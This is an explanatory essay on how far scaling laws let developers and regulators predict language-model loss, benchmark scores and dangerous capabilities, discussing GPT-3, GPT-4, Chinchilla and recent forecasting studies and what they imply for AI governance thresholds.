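# Predictability and Surprise in AI Scaling as a Premise of AI Governance

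## What the premise says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers improve these models in large part by scaling them, which means giving them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more text to learn from and more computation. As developers scale a model up, its errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve. They can plot that curve from small, cheap models before paying for a large one, as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did for GPT-4. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law.

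Some people argue from this regularity that if a developer knows how good its next model will be before training it, then the developer and the government that oversees it can also foresee dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. With enough warning, both could have safeguards ready in time. Company safety policies and laws rely on this premise to different degrees, and some depend on a fairly strong version of it.

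*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), is the best-known statement of the contrary view. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they accepted the scaling laws, which some of them had helped to establish. They argued that large models combine a predictable loss (the error in predicting text) with specific capabilities that nobody can predict. They thought this combination was awkward in practice. Predictable returns attract investment because a company can work out roughly what a given improvement will cost, but the company finds out only afterwards what else it will get for its money, good or bad.

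Their plainest example is arithmetic in GPT-3, which OpenAI built in several sizes in 2020. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A researcher who had only the models below 6 billion would have seen accuracy stay near zero. GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so these figures don't show how steep the rise was. Researchers also dispute how much of such jumps comes from the models and how much from all-or-nothing scoring.

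Ganguli and colleagues add two more cases. DeepMind's Gopher model scored under 30% on a multiple-choice test of language understanding at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. Random guessing would score 25%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought only very small gains. This jump is less surprising than the addition result because 13% is still a low score.

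### What a loss measures

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The loss summarises how well it does this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

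L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on through all n tokens. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach zero on real text because it is never fully predictable.

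Raising e to the power of −L converts the loss into a more readable number, the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is a kind of typical probability for the correct token. For example, if a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.90 and the next one 0.18, the negative logarithms are 0.105 and 1.715, their average is 0.91, and e to the power of −0.91 is 0.40. The ordinary average of 0.90 and 0.18 is 0.54. The geometric mean is lower because the loss rises steeply when a model puts most of its probability on wrong tokens. For the same reason, a loss of 0.91 does not mean that the model's first guess is right 40% of the time.

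Companies had long published losses in their papers on particular models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a longer series in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), covering 13 of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Pachocki argued that developers should adopt loss as a common measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. The losses in the table are from the essay, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the probabilities are calculated from them using the conversion above.

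| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

These are small steps on paper. Nobody looking at a move from 0.40 to 0.47 could read new theorems off it.

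The numbers also depend on the text used to measure them. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI used text from its own codebase that it had held out of training. The way a company splits text into tokens also affects the result. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token without making its models any better. A loss of 0.8 at one company therefore can't be compared directly with a loss of 0.8 at another without adjusting for these differences.

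Because the loss is an average, it can barely change even when a model gets much better at one task. Suppose that one token in every 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The model goes from useless to useful at arithmetic, and its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but this lowers the overall loss by only 0.000045 nats. Ganguli and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes smoothly. They compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day.

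### Two stages of training

The loss in these figures describes only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model solves tasks and behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and a harness (the software around the model, with its tools and instructions) lets the model apply it.

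In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend at all on the later stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. He still rates loss highly as a research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the forecast does not cover the later stage, which limits it a good deal because users and attackers work with the finished model.

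Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model, including both pretraining and post-training. In an analysis of GPT-5's training, the research group Epoch AI found that compute for teaching models to reason in post-training had been growing much faster than compute for pretraining. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in how much of it was used in each stage.

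### The four links from compute to risk

Someone who wants to get from a planned training run to a forecast of harm has to make four separate predictions.

1. From compute to loss: how well will a model predict text, given the computation, data and parameters that go into it?
2. From loss to test score: how will a model with that loss do on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers?
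3. From test score to dangerous capability: does a high mark mean that the model could help bring about severe harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack on its own against a real and defended network?
4. From dangerous capability to risk: who will have access to the model, what will they want to do with it, and how well can others defend themselves?

A forecast of risk needs all four links to hold. If each held 80% of the time and failures were independent, all four would hold together only about 41% of the time. The real failures are surely not independent and nobody knows the true rates, so this calculation only illustrates the structure of the problem. Still, it shows how someone can be right that scaling laws are remarkably accurate but wrong about what regulators can do with them.

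Some forecasts leave out a link. Pachocki goes directly from loss to "transformative capabilities", with no benchmark in between. Other forecasters extrapolate test scores and never mention loss. The omitted relationships still have to hold for the forecast to be right, but the forecaster is no longer checking them.

Much of AI governance depends on when test scores become evidence of danger. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires further safeguards. A company can prepare for a threshold only if it expects the capability before the model has it. Somebody also has to run the right test to notice that a model has crossed the threshold, which is a requirement that is easy to underrate.

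Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would reoffend. They believe that nobody should use language models for this, and chose the task partly for that reason. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that an earlier investigation had found to be inaccurate and racially biased. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Neither program predicted well, but nobody had built the language model for this task, and a developer who never tried it would not have known that the model could make such predictions. An existing model, which people may already be using, can therefore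 have abilities that its developer doesn't know about.

The same paper, however, reports that the rate at which models produced rude or disrespectful text rose smoothly with model size. A harmful tendency can therefore follow a curve, as loss does, and a developer can extrapolate one that does. The unpredictability thesis is about specific capabilities for which no one has such a curve, and it would be a mistake to apply it to everything harmful that a model might do.

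### Whether, at what scale, and when

People who call a capability predictable or unpredictable often mean different things. They may be talking about whether it will appear at all, at what scale, or on what date. Before GPT-3, a researcher could have correctly predicted that language models would one day add three-digit numbers while having no idea whether this would take ten billion parameters or ten trillion.

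Dates are even harder to predict, because a forecaster must also know how fast developers will reach a given scale, which depends on their budgets, chips and research. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A drop of 0.1 that would have taken about four and a half years at the old pace now takes about eight months. A forecaster who knew exactly which abilities arrive at which loss, but assumed the old pace would continue, would still have been wrong about the dates by years.

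Pachocki predicts that something transformative will happen at the scale where losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, but in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. His forecast is useful for deciding when to be careful, but of little use for deciding whether to stock vaccines or patch software.

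Matching abilities to losses is much easier in hindsight. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that as OpenAI's numbers fell, its models became capable of fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open mathematical problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied to the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on it. The blogger thezvi (2026) reproduces his remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The remark is a social media post, not a survey of past forecasts. It also covers only predictions that tie an ability to a loss, and a person might have predicted an ability by date or from test scores instead.

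### Who is surprised

A capability that surprises the public may already be familiar to the company that built it, because developers can see their own losses, partly trained models and unreleased models. Kaplan observes that laboratories rarely share data on pretraining loss, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI hesitated to do so because competitors could see from the figures where the company stood. OpenAI's series goes back to GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, and includes an internal model that OpenAI had not released, but outsiders first saw the series in November 2026. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, less than two weeks after OpenAI's.

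When a new ability surprises the public, it matters whether the developer was surprised too. If only outsiders were surprised, disclosure rules or access for independent testers could have given them the information they lacked. If the developer was also surprised, it had no warning to disclose. For example, if OpenAI had published every measurement it had from the GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters, readers would have seen the same flat line for addition that its own staff saw.

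Users sometimes discover what a system can do before its developers do. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject they liked, so a product with one apparent purpose gave them access to the whole model.

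## Predicting training loss from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4

The link from compute to loss has the best record of the four, and developers have a commercial reason to predict it accurately. A very large training run costs too much to repeat, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that doing much tuning on the large model itself is not feasible either. The developer therefore has to choose the settings on small models and rely on them at full size.

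### How the forecast works

1. Fix a recipe: the architecture (the design of the network), the mix of training text, and rules for adjusting everything else as the model grows, such as how much text it gets per parameter.
2. Train several small models by that recipe with different amounts of compute, and measure their losses on the same text, which none of them saw in training.
3. Fit a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to the results.
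4. Put the compute of the planned large run into the formula and write down the answer.
5. Train the large model and compare.

In the formula, C is training compute and c is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. The exponent b is negative, so aC^b shrinks towards zero as compute grows. For MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the fitted formula L = 0.696 + 0.428(C/10²²)^(−0.177). Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above 0.696. The formula gives a loss of 1.124 at 10²² FLOP and 0.885 at 10²⁴.

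In this invented example, C is a run's compute as a share of the large run's, so the large run has C = 1. The true law is L = 0.7 + 0.2·C^(−0.1), but the developer doesn't know this and has only the first three rows of the table.

| Compute (large run = 1) | Loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.202 | |
| 10⁻³ | 1.099 | 0.103 |
| 10⁻² | 1.017 | 0.082 |
| 10⁻¹ (forecast) | 0.952 | 0.065 |
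| 1 (forecast) | 0.900 | 0.052 |

Each drop is about 79% of the one before. Continuing that pattern for two more rows gives 0.900, which is correct.

Suppose the developer leaves out the floor and fits a plain power law, aC^b, to the last two small runs. This assumes that the loss itself falls by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute. It fell by 7.5% between those two runs, so two more falls of that size give a forecast of 0.871. That is only 0.029, or about 3%, too low, but on OpenAI's scale the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is about 0.08. To reach 0.871, the developer would need nearly five times the compute it had planned.

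### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal codebase, which had been kept out of the training data. OpenAI chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures, and the codebase because it was large and convenient. The researchers made the prediction shortly after the large run started, without looking at any partial results from it, so it was a real forecast. However, the recorded prediction came too late to inform the decision to start the run.

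OpenAI wrote that the fitted law predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and showed the match on a chart, but gave no percentage error. It also withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation.

The second forecast was about ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems that ask for short Python functions, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over the problems, and found that the result followed a power law:

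−(average log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

This formula needs no floor, since a model that always succeeds has a log pass rate of zero. The small models used for this forecast were trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before training began.

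The published chart shows the third-easiest bucket, where OpenAI called its predictions very accurate. OpenAI said its predictions for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

That miss matters less than the problems OpenAI left out. The forecast covered only programming problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. OpenAI suspected that the same power law held for the hardest problems, but it couldn't check. A new ability would show up on those problems, so a safety team would also want to know about tasks that the small models could not do at all.

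OpenAI reported one reversal of a scaling trend, on a task called "hindsight neglect". The model reads about a bet someone took, including the odds, the stakes and the outcome, and has to judge whether the decision was right given what the person knew at the time. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse. Accuracy had been falling as models grew, but it rose with GPT-4, when extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted a further fall.

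The reversal was good news, but nothing in the earlier scores indicated it, and OpenAI gave the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. Its loss forecast didn't help either, because the loss fell throughout.

### What has to stay the same

A fitted curve describes only one training recipe. A disagreement over how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text showed how much this matters.

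In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its parameters, its data and its compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the exponents were small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many. People were impressed that the relationship held over many orders of magnitude. Kaplan's team also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models, with the best number of parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, which lowers that exponent to about 0.5.

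For a thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponent implies about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's implies about 32 times as much of each. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the lab's earlier Gopher model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better. Gopher, GPT-3 and other large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size.

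A forecaster who relied on the older recipe would therefore have predicted too high a loss for a given amount of compute. The model would have turned out stronger than forecast, which is the worse kind of error for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities.

Researchers have since explained much of why two careful teams disagreed. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), used Hoffmann's formula to simulate 20 models of the sizes Kaplan had used, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Like Kaplan's team, they left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. The fit to this simulated data gave an exponent close to 0.73. Kaplan's result was roughly what Hoffmann's formula implies for small models when embedding parameters are left out, but it was inaccurate when people applied it to much larger models.

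Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, treat the method of counting parameters as less important. They tried six methods and got a reasonable scaling law from each. But they tested whether the law predicts loss, while Pearce and Song tested whether it gives the right split between parameters and data, so both findings can be true.

Training recipes keep changing, which changes the loss a company can reach with a given amount of compute. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a post of September 2026, the AI company Magic reported that it had matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times less compute. The saving varied with the test text, from 45 times on research papers and 48 times on private code to 127 times on mathematical reasoning. A regulator who knows only how much compute a company plans to use therefore can't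 work out the loss from another company's curve.

The data has to stay the same as well. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that a change in the data or training method can change the curve itself, which is worse than adding noise to it. Developers do change their data as they scale up, partly because they run out of good text and have to repeat it. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for this by including text quality and repetition in the formula. On data mixtures and model sizes outside the fit, up to 7 billion parameters, its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%. A developer can therefore allow for a change in data if it knows about the change and has small runs that measure the effect.

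Small runs are less useful for predicting instability, because some problems become serious only in a large model. When the open research project Marin scaled up its existing recipe from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, but with many more sudden jumps in loss than in the smaller model. Some outside observers told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. A scaling law has no term for such jumps, so forecasting with one means assuming that the large run will train as smoothly as the small ones did.

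The floor is also hard to estimate because nobody can observe it directly. In the invented example, poor settings might leave the middle run with a loss of 1.104 instead of 1.099, an error of less than half a percent. A curve through the three points would then have a floor of 0.34 instead of 0.70, and the forecast for the large run would drop from 0.900 to 0.872. Real forecasters use more than three runs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lourie and colleagues compared several independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data but diverged further from it, and their estimates of the floor varied greatly.

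This can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a workable range. The design now in common use ("pre-norm") stayed ahead when both designs shared a floor, but when each had its own, the older design ("post-norm") appeared to overtake it at sizes beyond any they had tested. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better near the sizes they had tested, where the law is most reliable.

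Even with plenty of runs, the choice of formula affects the forecast. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a new one on the same set of runs. Both fitted closely, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit), but the new formula had about a third of the error when extrapolating to larger models. A good fit to small runs is therefore weak evidence of an accurate forecast. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) takes the 245 runs from the Chinchilla work and uses the models with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the larger ones. A power law missed by 1.34% on average, and a more flexible curved formula missed by 0.79%.

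### How far small runs can be trusted

The most convincing tests are forecasts published before the result was known. Marin has published two such forecasts. For Delphi, its family of models for studying scaling, the team forecast the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run that trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the smaller models in the family, reports an error within 0.2%. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run.

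The other was for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team preregistered a loss of 2.252 and the model achieved a lower one. A regulator who had treated 2.252 as the lowest loss the model could reach would have been wrong, though perhaps not by much.

Bu and colleagues at Meta tried to predict the loss of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 throughout training as well as at the end. They extrapolated about 130-fold in compute and came within 0.3% of the final loss. This is weaker evidence than Marin's because they did the work after Microsoft had published its results, took the formula for the final loss from Microsoft, and used three early checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) from the large run in their fit. OpenAI had used no results from GPT-4's own run.

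| Forecast | Gap in compute | Error in final loss | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | at least 10,000 times | "high accuracy", no figure | shortly after the run began |
| Marin, largest Delphi model | 300 times | within 0.2% | registered in advance |
| Bu and colleagues, MAI-Base-2 | about 130 times | within 0.3% | after the run, using three early checkpoints |

At a loss of 0.9, an error of 0.3% is about 0.003, far smaller than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so forecasts this accurate can easily tell one generation of models from the next. The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones, and all five had losses within 0.66% of the predictions.

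There is less agreement about how small these runs can be. Bu and colleagues recommend using models with at least 2 billion parameters when training on 20 tokens of text per parameter. Lourie and colleagues found scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single chip. But this required a very thorough search for good hyperparameters (settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters). When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one that extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

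Lourie and colleagues attribute this to small models' sensitivity to tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations they tried came close to the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. A careless search therefore hurts the small runs most and distorts the part of the curve from which the forecaster extrapolates. Even with good tuning, they had success over about one order of magnitude, and they advise against relying on extrapolation alone beyond that. Marin's 300-fold forecast doesn't conflict with this result, because it started from much larger models and a recipe worked out in advance. But a developer can't assume its own forecast will be as accurate as Marin's just because it has fitted a curve.

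An outsider may be able to predict training loss from fewer models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that model families often scale so similarly that a forecaster can use a single model from the target family and borrow the rest of the formula from other families. The researchers fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws using 485 trained models, according to MIT News. The outsider would still need at least one model with the same architecture and a record of its loss, which the leading companies rarely publish.

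## Predicting test scores from loss or compute

Developers can forecast a run's loss to within a fraction of a percent, but users and regulators care more about downstream performance, which is how the model scores on tasks. Forecasts of these scores are less accurate, and are often off by 2 to 4 percentage points on tests where scores follow a clear trend. Scores on other tests follow no usable trend, and forecasters often leave those tests out of their studies.

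### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method forecasts a model's loss, then predicts its test score from that loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* to predict the scores of two open OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained 16 smaller "ladder" models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mix of text. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

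The tests were multiple-choice. One question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, describes a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, then offers four ways the story might continue. The researchers gave the model each ending as ordinary text and counted the one with the lowest loss as its answer. For each test they fitted two formulas:

Task loss: L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

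N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the model's loss on the correct answers alone. The accuracy formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near random guessing while the loss is high, rises steeply around L₀, and levels off near its maximum.

Both forecasts came within 2 points on four of the eight tests, including HellaSwag and MMLU (a test of school and professional knowledge). Across all eight tests, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one.

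Because of the S shape, a small error in forecasting loss can cause a large error in forecasting the score. In an invented example, accuracy on a four-choice test is 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10(L − 0.8))), where L is the task loss. If a developer forecasts a loss of 0.80 and gets 0.85, accuracy will be 53% instead of the expected 63%. The same error at a loss of 1.20 changes accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Score forecasts are therefore least reliable when a model is partway through learning a task.

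Bhagia and colleagues also found a way to tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. They measured how much a small model's loss on each test varied over its last ten checkpoints. Tests with more variation tended to have larger errors in the accuracy step, with a correlation of 0.82. They had already dropped two tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, as too noisy, so the 4-point average error covers only tests that already looked predictable.

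The question format also helped the prediction. Another way to test models is to list the choices in the prompt and ask for a letter. The ladder models would have scored no better than chance in that format, because models show no ability in it until they have several billion parameters.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies the same method to each test and then combines the results into one score, called CORE. The forecast was 0.3837 and the model scored 0.3865.

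### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether. Working at Apple, they fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores used a formula of this kind. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. If α is 0.2 and a model scores 2%, five successive tenfold increases in compute raise its score to about 8%, 21%, 37%, 54% and 68%. The gains grow at first and then shrink, so this formula also produces an S-shaped curve, with only two numbers to fit.

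They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points over 12 tests, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A similar formula for programming problems, where the model is allowed several attempts, had a relative error of about 8% on held-out results.

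In Krajewski and colleagues' own comparison, the direct method had a relative error of about 2%, against more than 6% for methods that go through the loss. They think those methods do worse because the accuracy step amplifies errors from the loss step. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite: when they predicted accuracy in a single step, they missed by more than 30 points on average. But Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed and predicted only a short way ahead, while Bhagia and colleagues predicted the OLMo 2 models, which used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. Neither result settles which method a developer should prefer for a very large jump in compute.

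When the Apple team changed the training data to C4, a collection of general web text, scores on several general tests still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in whether they can program, and a forecaster can't predict this from compute alone.

### Learning from other people's models

Most outsiders can't train a series of models of increasing size, but they can test published ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. It compressed these scores with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combined ones. Three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation between models, and one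 of them, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80%.

Their law has two parts:

log-odds of success on a new task ≈ β·S + α

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

S stands for the combined scores. The values θ_f and ν_f differ between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The relationship between S and performance on the new task is the same for every family, so a single fit can include all the models.

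They fitted the law to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones. The typical error, calculated as the square root of their mean squared error, was about 6 points on a Persian question-answering task, compared with 14 for a law based on compute alone. On two-digit multiplication, it was about 10 points, compared with 35. They published their formulas in May 2024, tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the predictions held up.

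Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. They used weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one set of these tasks, with a typical error of about 1.5 points. On another set, their prediction for GPT-4 was off by about 6 points. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since each test had only one or two held-out models.

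However, S comes from the new model's own benchmark scores, so somebody has to build the model first. A forecaster could estimate S from planned compute using earlier models in the same family, but that adds another source of error.

Average scores are also a poor guide to how well the best developers can do with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the upper edge of scores at each level of compute, which they call a capability boundary. The boundary is a sigmoid in the logarithm of pretraining compute, fitted to about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 so that 98% of finished models at each level of compute should score below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA, a set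 of graduate-level science questions.

To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is weak evidence that the line is accurate, because a line drawn far above every model would also miss the target by only 2 points. On a measure that penalises lines for being too high as well as too low, the sigmoid's error was about 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Knowing compute therefore improves the forecast, but recent models' scores alone provide most of its accuracy.

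Mathematics was the clearest exception, because the boundary kept rising. In a related fit based on model size, the score attainable with 13 billion parameters on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. If a regulator had exempted models of that size because they were bad at mathematics, that reason would have stopped being true within four years.

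### Using the probabilities behind the answers

A model that scores zero on a test may still be close to passing it, but the score doesn't show how close. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) try to measure this. They give the model a worked solution, written by a person or a stronger model, and record how well it predicts each token. One measurement is whether the correct token was among the model's top five guesses. A weighting scheme can then give more weight to rare tokens, or to places where the model was unsure. Combining ten measurements with eight weighting schemes gives 80 proxy metrics.

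Ranking 18 models with these metrics on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order on tests held out from the fit. Ranking the same models by their loss on general web text gave only 0.36. Loss is a poor guide to test scores when the models come from different developers and were trained on different data.

Patel and colleagues also followed a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They used the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 points with the proxy metrics, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. However, the proxies were the most accurate predictors on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the prediction from compute was almost exact, while the prediction from the proxies was off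 by 6.9 points.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the records of 144 open training runs. The network uses the first 20% of a new run to predict scores on 66 tasks for the rest of the run. Its average error was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a sigmoid based on loss, even though the researchers gave the sigmoid the true future loss. The sigmoid's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones.

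One of Hu and colleagues' side experiments is stronger evidence against the idea that loss predicts scores. They trained one version of the network on past test scores only, and another that also received the average probability the model gave to ordinary text. The version trained on scores alone did better on eight of the ten main tests. They think averaging discards the useful detail, and their best version receives each token's probability separately.

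### Why multiple-choice scores drift away from the loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the predictability goes. They took five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the steps of scoring:

1. Take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
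2. Turn it into a probability.
3. Discard everything except the listed choices, and rescale so that their probabilities add up to 1.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest probability, and wrong otherwise.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, the correlation was that strong for only about 40% of the questions, and marking answers right or wrong weakened it further.

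Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong answers, as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong answer has 0.2 and the model gets the question right. If one wrong answer has all 0.6, the model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer still has a probability of 0.4.

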